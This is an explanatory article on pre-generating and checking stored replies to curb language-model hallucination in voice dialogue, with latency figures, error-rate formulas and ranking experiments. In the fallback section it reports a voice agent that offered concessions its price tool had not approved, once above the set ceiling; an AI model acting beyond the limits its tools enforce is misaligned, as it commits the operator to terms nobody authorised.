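# Pre-generating and checking language-model replies to prevent factual errors in real-time dialogue

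## What pre-generation is and where its errors can arise

In pre-generation, a language model writes a dialogue system's replies before anyone needs them. People or software check these replies and store the ones that pass. When a user asks something, the system picks a stored reply instead of generating a new one. The aim is to keep the model's false statements from reaching users, especially in spoken conversation, where a reply should start within about a second, which leaves little time for checking.

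An imaginary bank lets customers cancel a scheduled payment until midnight on the day before it is due. A customer calls to ask how to cancel one. Under live generation, speech recognition turns the question into text, a language model writes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. If the model writes that the customer can cancel in the app up to and including the day of payment, the sentence is fluent but wrong by one day. The synthesiser can start speaking this sentence while the model is still writing the next one, so nobody checks it against the bank's rules first. A customer who relies on it could try to cancel on the day of payment and find that the money has gone.

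A response bank is a stored set of checked replies. In this example, a language model wrote several candidates, or replies not yet accepted or rejected, weeks before the call. An employee checked them against the bank's payment rules, rejected one with the wrong deadline and approved another. When the customer calls and asks the question, the software finds the approved reply and plays it. If the customer then asks whether the same deadline applies to a payment to Japan, and nobody prepared a reply to that, the system needs a fallback. It can pass the call to a person, decline to answer, or have a language model write a reply during the call.

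### Hallucination and the one-second budget

The wrong deadline is a hallucination, a term researchers use in two overlapping senses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a plausible falsehood. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses it for text that contradicts the source the system was given or adds something the source does not support. In one of the survey's examples, the source gives a hotel's name and a moderate price range. An output that puts the hotel in a high price range contradicts the source. An output that places the hotel in San Diego adds something the source does not mention, though it may be true. A telephone service has to guard against both kinds of error, so it is useful to define a hallucination broadly, as a statement by a language model that is false, or unsupported by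 its sources, but presented as fact.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models do this because training and test scoring reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. They asked one model three times for a researcher's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also argue that producing valid statements is in some sense harder than judging whether a statement is valid, which is encouraging for checking replies, provided there is time to do it.

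Spoken conversation leaves little time to prepare a reply. Meyer (2023), in *Timing in Conversation*, reviews studies of recorded talk in which the median gap between speakers is often under 300 milliseconds. Another review, *Human turn-taking development*, cites an average of 59 milliseconds across 24 languages. People cannot compose a sentence that fast, since even a simple one can take a second or more to prepare in the laboratory. They keep the gap short by planning their answer while the other person is still talking, which is a form of pre-generation.

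A voice agent that waits for the user to finish a question has to complete several steps in the pause before it replies. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) sets out a latency budget for voice agents. Detecting that the user has finished and recognising the words take 150 to 300 milliseconds. The language model then gets about 500 milliseconds to produce its first token (a word or part of one), and speech synthesis needs another 100 to 200 before the first sound. The total is 750 milliseconds to one second, so at most a quarter of a second remains for a check, when the model has only begun its reply.

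Current systems exceed this budget even without fact-checking. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) ran fourteen voice systems through simulated calls to a utility company and measured median delays from 1.62 to 5.28 seconds. *TASTE2* (2026) reports delays of 1.1 to 2.2 seconds for ChatGPT Voice, depending on how long the user had been speaking. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same recorded haulier to three agents negotiating freight prices and measured median waits between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds. In the two agents with separate recognition, language and synthesis stages, the language model took almost 0.7 seconds to deliver the first piece of its answer. Calling an outside tool, for instance to validate a price, added about a second in all three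 agents. A stored reply can save the time spent on the language model, and on the tool call if the reply needs no fresh data. It does not shorten the time needed to decide that the caller has finished or to move sound across a network.

Developers also shorten the wait by playing the start of a reply before the rest has been generated. *A Latency-Optimized LLM-based Multimodal Dialogue System for Embodied Conversational Agents in VR* (Kühlem, Ehret and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual museum guide that sends each sentence to the speech synthesiser as soon as it is complete. This saved 0.46 seconds on average, in a system that took about 1.55 seconds to respond. That saving is lost if a checker has to read the whole reply before the user hears any of it.

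Some checks are fast enough to run during a live conversation. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that returns a single verdict, allow or block, in a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds. When a filter blocks a sentence, however, the system still needs something else to say. Time is more of a problem for slower work, such as looking up the bank's cancellation rule, comparing each claim with it and writing a correct reply when the first one fails.

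### From predicted question to stored reply

Developers start building a response bank by predicting what users will say, and these predictions limit every later step. A company can base them on its old call records, but many of the things people say come up only rarely. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), which describes Google's system for suggesting answers to e-mails, reports that in a sample of ten million short replies, more than 40% occurred only once. Once developers have their predictions, a language model writes candidate replies to each predicted question, and usually some alternative wordings of the question.

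Next, people or software check the candidate replies and keep only those that pass. No caller is waiting, so a check can take minutes, consult several documents or go through two reviewers, within the limits of money and patience. Each approved reply goes into the response bank with the question it answers and, in a careful system, its supporting document and the date of the check.

At run time the system must decide which stored reply, if any, answers what the user has just said. This step is matching, and it commonly relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and training arranges these lists so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The software computes the embeddings of all stored questions beforehand. When the customer speaks, it computes one more, x, and compares it with each stored embedding q, often by the cosine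 of the angle between them:

similarity(x, q) = (x · q) / (‖x‖ ‖q‖)

Here x · q is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and ‖x‖ and ‖q‖ are the lengths of the two lists when each is treated as an arrow in space. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way. The system picks the stored question with the highest value and plays its reply only if that value reaches a similarity threshold. A store searched by meaning rather than exact wording is called a semantic cache.

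A system can also compare the user's message directly with the stored replies instead of with stored questions. In *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017) trained one network to embed incoming e-mails and another to embed replies, so that the dot product of the two embeddings was high when the reply had actually followed the e-mail. Because the reply embeddings do not depend on the incoming e-mail, Google could compute them all in advance and embed only the new e-mail when it arrived.

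The threshold is hard to set because a wrong match can score higher than a right one. Suppose, with invented scores, that the response bank has a stored reply to "How do I cancel a payment?" A customer who says "I need to stop some money going out tomorrow" wants that reply, but the match might score 0.84. A customer who asks "How do I cancel a payee?" wants a different reply, but the match might score 0.91 because the question shares nearly all its words with the stored one. No threshold would accept the first match and reject the second. Raising the threshold reduces false hits, which are stored replies given to questions they do not answer, but it also lowers the hit rate, the share of user turns that the response bank answers, and sends more callers to the fallback.

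### What a response bank can hold

Whole replies are the simplest form of stored material and the easiest to reason about, because the person who vets them reads exactly what the user will hear. They suit questions that have the same answer for everyone, but they cannot answer questions that depend on a customer's own details, such as how much money will leave their account on Friday.

To use the same pre-generated reply for every customer, the system needs a template, which is a sentence with gaps that it fills at run time, such as "Your payment of [amount] to [payee] goes out on [date]." Dialogue researchers call these gaps slots. *Crossing the Conversational Chasm* (Razumovskaia, Glavaš and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them from the user's side with a request for flights from Boston to New York today, from which the system extracts a departure place, a destination and a day. The reviewer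 of a template has approved only its fixed wording, and the details that matter most to the caller come later from a database or the speech recogniser.

A dialogue plan stores instructions instead of sentences. Maraev, Berman and Larsson (2025), in *Combining Information State Update, Harel Statecharts and LLMs for controllable and flexible Conversational AI*, gave the language model GPT-4o a short sample conversation about where a lecture takes place, along with the format that a plan must follow. The model wrote a three-step plan to find out the course, find out the day, and look up the room in a database. A conventional program then runs the plan by fixed rules. It keeps a stack of open questions, so the plan's author does not have to write out every route a conversation might take. The Swedish company Talkamatic builds commercial systems on this idea under the name Pre-Generative Conversational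 AI. Approving such a plan means approving a great many conversations, most of which nobody will have read.

Replies can also be pre-generated only moments before they are used. *Voice-Light* (Braun, 2026) describes a voice agent that starts preparing a reply within about 160 milliseconds of the user falling silent, before it has confirmed that the user has finished. The agent withholds the text and audio until the final transcript arrives. It releases the reply if that transcript differs from the provisional one only in details such as punctuation or capitalization, and discards it if a word has changed. These checks confirm that the reply was prepared for what the user said, but they don't test whether it is true. Preparing replies this way helps against hallucination only if the developer uses the time gained for a factual check, which must be automated because no human reviewer works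 that fast.

### Precursors

Systems that answer from prepared material are older than language models. Early ones parsed the user's words with hand-written rules and produced responses from hand-written flowcharts, so their errors could come only from the people who wrote them. Henderson and colleagues call these systems brittle and limited to situations the designer had imagined, and note that it was often best to keep the subject narrow.

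Later systems dropped the scripts and selected replies from a fixed set that people had written in real conversations, for example on Reddit. Razumovskaia and colleagues credit these systems with fluent and grammatical replies, at a time when replies generated by neural networks were often vague or incoherent. However, the systems depended on the size of the collection, and nothing in the method ensured that the replies were true.

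Google's Smart Reply added the offline preparation and the checking. Its developers collected a few million frequent sentences from anonymised e-mail and grouped them by intent, starting from about 100 hand-made groups with a few examples each. Human raters then validated the resulting groups. At run time a neural network scored possible replies, but the search could follow only word sequences that led to an approved sentence. Another network determined whether to suggest any replies, and the system suggested them for roughly 11% of messages. By 2016 it was assisting with 10% of replies sent from the mobile version of Inbox, a Google e-mail program.

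The task was easier than checking facts, so success at it does not prove that the approach works for facts. Kannan and colleagues had the raters judge whether a sentence belonged to its group, for instance whether it was a way of saying thank you. "Sure, I'll be there" needs no fact-checking until a particular person sends it, and that person chose it from three suggestions on a screen, whereas the bank's caller hears one answer and cannot judge it.

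### Five places where an error can enter

A response bank can still give users a false statement, or a true one that doesn't fit the conversation, if a false entry passes vetting, the system matches the user's message to the wrong entry, an entry becomes outdated, the system fills a slot incorrectly, or the fallback produces an error.

A false entry gets through when the checks don't test for the error. The lecture-room plan from Maraev and colleagues passed its automated tests even though GPT-4o had labelled courses, days and rooms as the same kind of thing. The system would therefore accept "Thursday" as a relevant answer to "Which course?", but the sample conversation didn't include such an answer. Checkers also make mistakes on what they do test. Meyer and colleagues ran the same 744 checks on recorded calls with two language models and a conventional program. Most of the checks covered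 precise matters, such as whether the agent had quoted the right sum. Each model agreed with the program about 99% of the time. When they disagreed, the program was right eight times and a model seven times.

Vetting cannot catch false hits, because the entry itself is correct. The customer who asks about removing a payee hears an accurate account of how to cancel a payment and may believe that the payee has been removed. Speech makes this worse, because the system may also mistake what kind of turn it has heard. In the freight negotiations of Popoca Moran and colleagues, callers sometimes said "ok" while the agent was speaking, only to show that they were listening. In 5 of 30 such test calls with the two staged systems, the agent took this for consent and registered a deal. Those agents wrote their replies live, but a response bank that relied on the same recogniser and turn detector would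 face the same problem.

An entry that was true when vetted can become false later, which makes it a stale entry. This happens to the reply approved in March if the bank moves its cancellation deadline from midnight to six in the evening. Pre-generation is at a disadvantage here, since a model that writes live with access to the current rules might get the new deadline right. The bank can record which document each reply depends on and vet the reply again when the document changes. It can also turn the deadline into a slot and read it from a database at each call, though this introduces a different risk.

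A slot can be filled with the wrong value even when the template is perfect. In one recorded line from the freight study, the speaker asked for 18,500 pesos, and the speech recogniser used by the two staged systems dropped the "five hundred" in 20 of 26 calls. Of the 12 agent answers that showed which amount the agent had taken in, 11 showed 18,000. This is a single line from one speaker, so the rate means little, but a template reading "You asked for [amount]" would have repeated the wrong figure in an approved sentence. A database can also return a figure that is accurate but answers a different question. In three of the utility company's test cases, the caller had an overdue instalment under a payment arrangement, but the account tool covered only ordinary bills and returned zero, which agents passed on to the caller.

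Questions the bank cannot answer go to the fallback, so a system's overall error rate is a weighted sum of the errors on stored replies and the errors on everything else. If the fallback is a person or a refusal, the drawbacks are mostly delay and annoyance. If it is live generation, hallucination becomes a risk again on the questions nobody foresaw. The third agent in the freight study, OpenAI's speech model GPT-Live, illustrates what unchecked speech can contain. When it needed a tool to approve a price or a concession, it usually started talking before the result came. In 61 of its 77 calls it offered at least one concession that the tool had not recorded, and in one call it offered 24,000 pesos, above the ceiling of 21,000, after the tool had rejected the amounts it tried. Callers are unlikely to notice such errors. In the utility calls, an AI model playing the customer judged 2,072 calls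 successful, but 54% of those were failures when Meyer and colleagues compared the agent's words and actions with what the task required.

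## Theory: what a fixed set of checked replies can guarantee

A system never hallucinates if all its stored replies are true, it recognises exactly when each one applies, and it declines to answer everything else. This doesn't contradict the well-known proof that hallucination is inevitable, because that proof concerns systems that answer an unlimited range of questions. The harder problem is that a real response bank meets each of these conditions only approximately, and small shortfalls can cancel the whole benefit.

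### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that it is "impossible to eliminate hallucination in LLMs" (large language models). They work in a formal world to avoid having to define truth in the real one. In this formal world, a question is any string of characters, and a function f gives each question exactly one correct answer. A language model is a program that always finishes with some output and has learned about f only from examples of questions with their correct answers. It hallucinates if, however many examples it has seen, its output still differs from f's answer on at least one question.

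The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from set theory. It starts with a table that has a row for every model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible question. Both lists are infinite, but they can be numbered. The proof then defines f so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's output, and so on down the diagonal. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. In a stronger version, the correct answer to question i differs from the outputs of the first i models, so model k gets question k and every later question wrong.

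The proof starts with a given model and then constructs a set of facts that the model gets wrong. So the theorem gives no reason to think that a particular model must be wrong about a bank's payment rules. Xu and colleagues do identify tasks that real models can't do, but these are heavy computations that few callers ask for, such as listing every string of a given length over a two-letter alphabet.

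The proof also rests on assumptions that a response bank doesn't meet. It assumes an endless supply of questions, because a program could store every correct answer to a finite list. It assumes that the model learns only from examples, and Xu and colleagues accept that their general theorem "is inapplicable" to a system that also draws on an outside database. Finally, it assumes that the model must at some point answer a question it has not seen. Under their formal definition, even "I don't know" would count as a hallucination, since it isn't the answer given by f. They drop this in their discussion, where they write, "If an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate." Their practical conclusion is therefore narrower than the title, namely that models trained only on question-answer pairs "will hallucinate when used as general problem solvers".

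Even for those models, inevitable hallucinations can still be rare. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove that a suitable algorithm with enough good training data can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. The two results are compatible because infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose the most common question makes up half of all those asked, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. A model that answers only the ten most common questions correctly gets infinitely many questions wrong, but it errs less than 0.1% of the time.

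### The fixed-list reply

In response to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, Kalai and colleagues argue that they are "inevitable only for base models". A base model has learned to imitate a large body of text but has not yet been trained further to act as an assistant. They point out that "a non-hallucinating model could be easily created" from a question-answer database and a calculator. It would answer a fixed set of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, work out sums such as 3 + 8, and output "I don't know" in all other cases. A response bank that refuses whenever it has no stored reply is the same system without the calculator.

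Their explanation of why base models do err starts from a lower bound:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, err_iiv is its error rate when sorting an even mix of valid and false statements, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements it could produce. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to statements it rates above a certain threshold with those statements' share of the training text. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, so errors must appear wherever true and false statements are hard to tell apart, as with birthdays, which can't be worked out from a person's name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

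The fixed-list system avoids the bound by being very badly calibrated. It gives all its probability to a few hundred sentences that make up almost none of the world's text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound no longer implies any errors. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work in which any model that generalises beyond its training data either produces some invalid statements or fails to produce the full range of valid ones. The fixed-list system fails in the second way, so even if it makes no errors, that is not evidence that a general assistant could avoid hallucination.

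The reply also depends on the system correctly identifying the question it has received. Exact lookup works for typed questions in a known form, but it would match almost no questions asked by telephone. Matching by similarity would answer more callers, including some whose question is not on the list. Questions can also be ambiguous. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. They exclude such cases from their definition of error, which depends only on the prompt and the response.

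Formal definitions of hallucination can also leave out truth. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is any statement found in the documents the training data come from. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. If the approved replies are treated as the source documents, a response bank can never hallucinate by this definition, even when a reviewer has approved a reply with the wrong deadline.

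### The error rate of the whole system

For a working service, the useful quantity is how often users hear something wrong. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, defines hallucination risk as the probability that a model hallucinates on an input drawn at random from those it receives. This risk depends on both the model and the mix of questions. A response bank answers some of those questions, and the rest go to the fallback.

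Let h be the hit rate, f the share of hits that are false, e the share of stored replies that are false or stale, and g the error rate of live generation on the remaining turns. On a hit, the system plays a reply to the wrong question with probability f. With probability 1 − f it finds the right reply, and that reply is false with probability e. The error rate on hits is therefore f + (1 − f)e. Weighting the two kinds of turn by how often they occur gives the overall error rate:

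E = h[f + (1 − f)e] + (1 − h)g

This formula simplifies by counting every false hit as an error. A caller who asks how to stop a payment and hears how to change its date may notice at once and ask again. The value of e must also weight each reply by how often people hear it. One stale reply among 200 is 0.5% of the entries, but if it answers a tenth of the correctly matched questions, it adds about ten percentage points to e. Wrongly filled slots also count toward e.

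With the illustrative values h = 0.40, f = 0.05, e = 0.01 and g = 0.08, the error rate on hits is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%. Hits contribute 0.40 × 0.0595 = 0.0238 and the other turns contribute 0.60 × 0.08 = 0.048, so E = 0.0718. If live generation would also have been wrong on 8% of the turns that the bank takes over, the overall error rate falls only from 8% to about 7.2%. Over a ten-turn call with independent errors, the chance of at least one error drops from 57% to 53%.

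Better vetting would help little here. Removing every false or stale reply would lower E only to 6.8%, while perfect matching with the original 1% of bad replies would lower it to 5.2%. Doing both would still leave E at 4.8%, because 60% of turns do not use the response bank.

The result is worse if live generation is already good at the common questions. Write c for its error rate on the turns that the bank takes over. Adding the bank changes the overall error rate by

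h[f + (1 − f)e − c]

so the bank helps only if its own error rate on hits is below c. If c is 3%, live generation alone errs on 0.40 × 0.03 + 0.60 × 0.08 = 6.0% of turns, and the bank raises this to 7.2%. A higher hit rate would increase the damage. With e at 1%, the bank breaks even only when false hits fall to about 2%.

In the second case, the bank nearly doubles the error rate on the questions it answers. Averages can hide this increase. Live generation errs on 6.0% of all turns and the bank errs on 5.95% of its hits, which makes the bank look harmless.

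There is some reason to expect c to be lower than g. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts that appear often in their training data, such as Einstein's birthday. But callers may often ask about facts that are rare in that data. Thousands of people may ask about one bank's cancellation deadline when it appears in only a few documents. Developers therefore have to measure live generation on the questions their own response bank covers.

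A stricter similarity threshold can turn the loss into a small gain. Suppose it cuts the hit rate to 25% and false hits to 1%, and live generation handles the 15% of turns that no longer hit, with a 3% error rate. The total error rate is then 0.25 × 0.0199 + 0.15 × 0.03 + 0.60 × 0.08, or about 5.7%, compared with 6.0% without a bank.

### Refusal as the fallback

If the system declines to answer whenever it has no stored reply, the term for live generation disappears. In the worked example, errors fall to 2.4% of turns, but 60% of turns go unanswered.

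| System | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live generation only, 8% error throughout | 92.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Live generation only, 3% error on common questions | 94.0% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Response bank, live generation as fallback | 92.8% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Response bank, refusal as fallback | 37.6% | 2.4% | 60% |
| Flawless response bank, refusal as fallback | 40.0% | 0% | 60% |

The last row is the fixed-list system of Kalai and colleagues. In the row above it, about 6% of the answers callers hear are still wrong. Refusal reduces errors by reducing the number of answers, and a system that refused everything would make no errors. Choosing between these rows requires judging how bad an error is compared with a refusal.

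Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests of language models that also applies here. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. In the example, live generation is right 92% of the time on questions that the bank lacks, so it scores better than refusal as long as a mistake loses less than 11.5 points. For the stored replies, which are right about 94% of the time, the limit is about 15.8 points. If a missed deadline does more harm than sixteen correct answers do good, the system should not play even the stored replies until its matching improves.

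### Replies that go out of date

The value of e rises whenever the facts change faster than reviewers can keep up. Suppose the facts behind each reply change at random, once a year on average, and a reviewer rechecks every reply every 30 days and corrects whatever has changed. Let x be the average number of changes between reviews, here 30/365 or about 0.08. The average share of stale replies is then

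1 − (1 − exp(−x))/x

which is close to x/2 when x is small. In this case it is 4%. Together with the original 1% of false replies, that makes e about 5% and raises E from 7.2% to 8.7%. The bank now does worse than live generation at 8%, assuming that live generation works from the current rules. Weekly reviews would reduce the stale share to about 1%.

Feedback from use might reveal a stale reply between reviews. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for the memories of AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in several steps. An agent can store the result of a chain of steps and answer the next similar question in one step. When the facts change, it keeps giving the stored answer. Many such systems count an entry's successes and failures to decide whether to keep it. The paper proves that giving successes and failures equal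 weight is a poor way to detect an entry that has become wrong only some of the time.

A changed deadline can have this effect. If the bank moves its cancellation deadline from midnight to six in the evening, a customer who cancels in the afternoon notices nothing wrong with the old reply. Suppose failures rise from 5% to 25% of uses. A counter that adds 1 for a failure, subtracts 1 for a success and never goes below zero still moves by 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per use on average. It therefore tends to fall back towards zero and raises the alarm only after an unusual run of failures. If each failure adds 7 instead, the counter moves by an average of −0.6 per use before the change and +1 after it.

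The best weight depends on how strongly each outcome indicates whether an entry is stale. For these rates, one failure should count as much as ln(0.25/0.05) / ln(0.95/0.75), or about 6.8, successes. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, with one false alarm per 160,000 uses of a healthy entry, the 7-to-1 counter detects the change after 41 uses on average, 5.7 times faster than equal weights. Counters with no limit on accumulated credit do worse still, because failures must first cancel the credit from a long good record. In the paper's models of the agent-memory systems ACE and ExpeL, the chance of never removing a stale entry is at least 50% for ACE and 89% for ExpeL.

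All these counters work only if someone or something establishes whether each answer was right. Simulated utility calls by Meyer and colleagues suggest that callers are unreliable judges of this. Being notified when the source information changes is more useful. Zhou and colleagues tested agents on questions about a knowledge base while editing its facts. When their system was notified of every edit, it discarded the affected entries and gave no stale answers. When it was notified of only half the edits, it gave 325 stale answers per 10,000 queries with discarding alone, and 28 after the weighted detector was added.

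### The certification load

Removing a stale reply leaves a gap until the system can trust a replacement. Zhou and colleagues work out how large this gap must be when the system has to judge each entry by its own record. They call an entry good if it is right with probability at least r₁ and bad if it is right with probability at most r₀. A policy is safe if the probability that it starts using a bad entry is at most δ in each period between changes in the facts.

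For an entry that is right with probability exactly r₁, one checked use provides on average this much evidence that it is not bad:

KL = r₁ ln(r₁/r₀) + (1 − r₁) ln((1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀))

The average evidence from each checked use is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can separate two hypotheses. To keep the risk at δ, the system needs ln(1/δ) of evidence, which takes about ln(1/δ)/KL checked uses. If a good entry is right 95% of the time, a bad one is right 75% of the time, and δ is 5%, the system needs about 21 checked uses. If it checks only a tenth of uses, an entry must be used about 210 times before the system can trust it.

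Let πᵢ be the share of all queries that ask question i, p the share of uses that the system checks, and ν the rate at which the facts behind each question change, per query to the whole service. A rare question takes longer to collect its checked uses, and the facts may change again before it has enough. For random changes, the probability that the current facts have lasted long enough is exp(−Θ/πᵢ), where

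Θ = ν ln(1/δ) / (p · KL)

is the certification load. Adding up the remaining queries over all questions gives the share that the system cannot safely answer from memory:

F(Θ) = Σ πᵢ (1 − exp(−Θ/πᵢ))

By the theorem, F(Θ) is a lower bound for every safe policy as δ approaches zero, in the worst case where good entries barely qualify as good. Neither announcing the changes nor preparing more candidates lowers this bound. A standard sequential test that restarts after each change comes close to it.

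Demand often follows Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common question has a share proportional to 1/iˢ. The limit then lies in a narrow range:

κ Θ^(1 − 1/s) − Θ ≤ F(Θ) ≤ κ Θ^(1 − 1/s)

where κ depends only on s. For s = 2, κ is about 1.38 and the exponent is one half. A load of 0.01 gives an upper value of 1.38 × 0.1 = 0.138 and a lower value of 0.128, so safe reuse must leave out about 13% to 14% of queries. With the reliabilities and checking rate above, this load means that the facts behind each question change about once per 21,000 queries. A service with 700 questions a day would reach it if they changed once a month.

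Most queries that lack a trusted reply are rare questions. The most common question makes up 61% of demand and lacks a trusted reply only 1.6% of the time, while the tenth makes up 0.6% of demand and lacks one 81% of the time. Halving the total share of queries without a trusted reply requires cutting the load to a quarter, for instance by checking four times as many uses. The share is much larger when demand is spread more evenly across questions. For s = 1.2, the value Zhou and colleagues used in their knowledge-base tests, the same load leaves 61% to 62% of queries without a trusted reply.

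These percentages are approximate at realistic levels of risk. In the paper's calculation for one question type with δ at 1%, a safe test leaves out 56% of queries. The formula gives 60% for the same case, and the proof shows only that the figure is at least 50%.

### Which assumptions fit a response bank

The model's central assumption is that each check reveals one success or failure. It was built for agent memories, and this assumption does not fit a whole reply that a reviewer has read. An agent's memory may cover many variants of a question and produce wrong answers to some, so estimating its reliability takes many trials. A fixed sentence about a deadline is either true or false, and a competent reviewer with the current rules can tell which in one reading. Zhou and colleagues draw a similar contrast with web crawlers, where fetching a page once makes the stored copy current again.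 For this kind of checking, the review-interval calculation is a better guide than the certification load.

The assumptions of random changes and uneven demand apply to dialogue more easily, though not perfectly. The theorem treats changes to different questions as independent, but a new price list can make fifty replies stale at once. The paper also limits its results to answers that can be checked by an exact verifier, such as a database query or a software test, which is rarely available for customer-service replies.

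The theorem doesn't cover one shortcut, which is to generate a live answer in the background and compare it with the stored one. In an example from the paper, an entry that always agrees can be trusted after 59 uses with no checks, while methods that use only checked results need at least 584. The shortcut requires scoring by exact match, so it doesn't extend to free-form sentences graded by a language model. It also shows only that the stored answer is no worse than the live one, and both may be wrong.

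The certification load applies most directly to matching. Suppose the bank introduces a separate deadline for payments abroad. The stored reply about cancelling a payment remains true for domestic payments, so a reviewer who checks it against the domestic rules will approve it again. But some callers who hear it are asking about payments abroad, where the new deadline applies. To find out how many, the bank has to check a sample of real calls. If the question is rarely asked, the rules may change again before the bank has collected enough calls.

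## Experiments on generating and checking candidate replies

A response bank contains false replies when a model writes them and vetting fails to remove them. To make this less likely, developers can have the model write many candidates and keep only the best, and check replies more thoroughly before storing them.

### Overgenerating and ranking

In overgenerate-and-rank, a model writes more candidates than needed and a program keeps the best one. The procedure starts with the content the reply must express. For the imaginary bank, this could be an action (cancelling a scheduled payment), a place (the app) and a deadline (midnight on the day before the payment is due). The model writes, say, ten candidates, with some randomness in its choice of words so that they differ. A scoring program then compares each candidate with the intended content. One candidate may leave out the app, another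 may give the wrong deadline, and another may add that cancelling is free, which the content didn't include. The program ranks the ten and either stores the highest or passes it to a reviewer.

Ramirez, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Generation of Dialogue Acts for Dialogue Systems via Few-Shot Response Generation*, build such a score from three factors:

score(y) = p(d | y, a) · p(a | y) · p(y)

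Here y is the candidate, a is the set of facts it should express, and d is its dialogue act (what the sentence does, such as recommending a game or asking about one). The factor p(d | y, a) is the probability that the candidate performs the right act, p(a | y) represents how accurately it expresses the facts, and p(y) measures fluency by how probable the wording is as ordinary English.

A live voice agent hardly has time to generate and rank ten candidates. Servers can write them in parallel, but the ranking needs complete replies, so the caller would wait for the slowest candidate and then for the scoring. Offline, no caller is waiting, and the developer does the work once per entry instead of once per call. If a reply takes 3 seconds to write and 20 seconds to check, one machine processing replies one at a time would take about 19 hours to handle ten candidates for each of 300 questions.

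Wrongly rejecting a good reply also does less harm offline. During a call, it makes the caller wait longer or leaves them without an answer. If the check runs weeks earlier, the model just writes another candidate, so developers can set the checker to reject anything doubtful.

### The Athena experiments

Some of the early evidence comes from Athena, a chatbot that a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz entered in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university dialogue systems. Athena talked about films, music, sport and television partly by filling hand-written templates with facts from the public database Wikidata. New combinations of facts usually needed new templates. In *Jurassic is (almost) All You Need*, Reed, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether a language model could turn such facts into sentences after seeing a few examples. They compared GPT-Neo, which has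 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), with Jurassic-1, which has 178 billion.

People then rated the outputs for semantic accuracy, the share of the input facts that an output expresses. They separately recorded whether the model had added information, and whether that information was true.

| Test | Model | Semantic accuracy | Outputs with true additions | Outputs with untrue additions |
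|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four topics, ten examples given | GPT-Neo | 77% | 22% | 11% |
| Four topics, ten examples given | Jurassic-1 | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of fact, two examples given | GPT-Neo | 41% | 15% | 12% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of fact, two examples given | Jurassic-1 | 72% | 13% | 4% |
| Video games, ten examples given | GPT-Neo | 83% | 16% | 12% |
| Video games, ten examples given | Jurassic-1 | 73% | 29% | 2% |

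(The paper's abstract gives 4% instead of 2% for the last figure.)

Semantic accuracy measures fidelity to the input, so a reply can score perfectly and still be false. In one test, the only fact in the input was that the film *The Black Cauldron* was based on literature. GPT-Neo wrote that it was based on a novel by Stephen King. This sentence has perfect semantic accuracy because it expresses the fact in the input, but the author was Lloyd Alexander. On video games, GPT-Neo expressed more of the input than Jurassic-1 did but made untrue additions six times as often. A candidate also gets a perfect score if it repeats an error in the input, such as last year's deadline supplied by the bank's developers.

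Reed and colleagues did not rank their outputs. Two years later, Ramirez and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had models write ten candidates per input and kept the top-ranked one. They called an output perfect if software judged that it had the right dialogue act and all the right facts. With Jurassic-1 and the best prompt, 37.2% of all candidates about video games were perfect, compared with 85.6% of the top-ranked ones. Ranking raised the share from 65% to 99% for televisions and from 36% to 81% for laptops. The paper's headline result is a semantic accuracy of 99.81%, which GPT-3 reached on video games, where all but two of its 360 outputs were perfect. A few other settings scored slightly higher.

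Ranking ten candidates gave a perfect output for 85.6% of inputs. If every candidate had an independent 37.2% chance of being perfect, 99% of inputs would have had at least one perfect candidate. The ranking would have found it, because it selected on the same two measures that define a perfect output. About 14% of inputs must therefore have had no perfect candidate. Mistakes cluster on these inputs, so doubling the number of candidates will help them less than the 37.2% average suggests.

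The results also depended on how the scores were combined. When Ramirez and colleagues multiplied the three factors, only 49% of the selected laptop descriptions were perfect, because a very fluent sentence can get a higher product than one that has all its facts. The 81% came from applying the criteria in strict order, keeping the candidates with the right dialogue act, then those with the most accurate facts, then those whose words overlapped most with the input, and considering fluency last.

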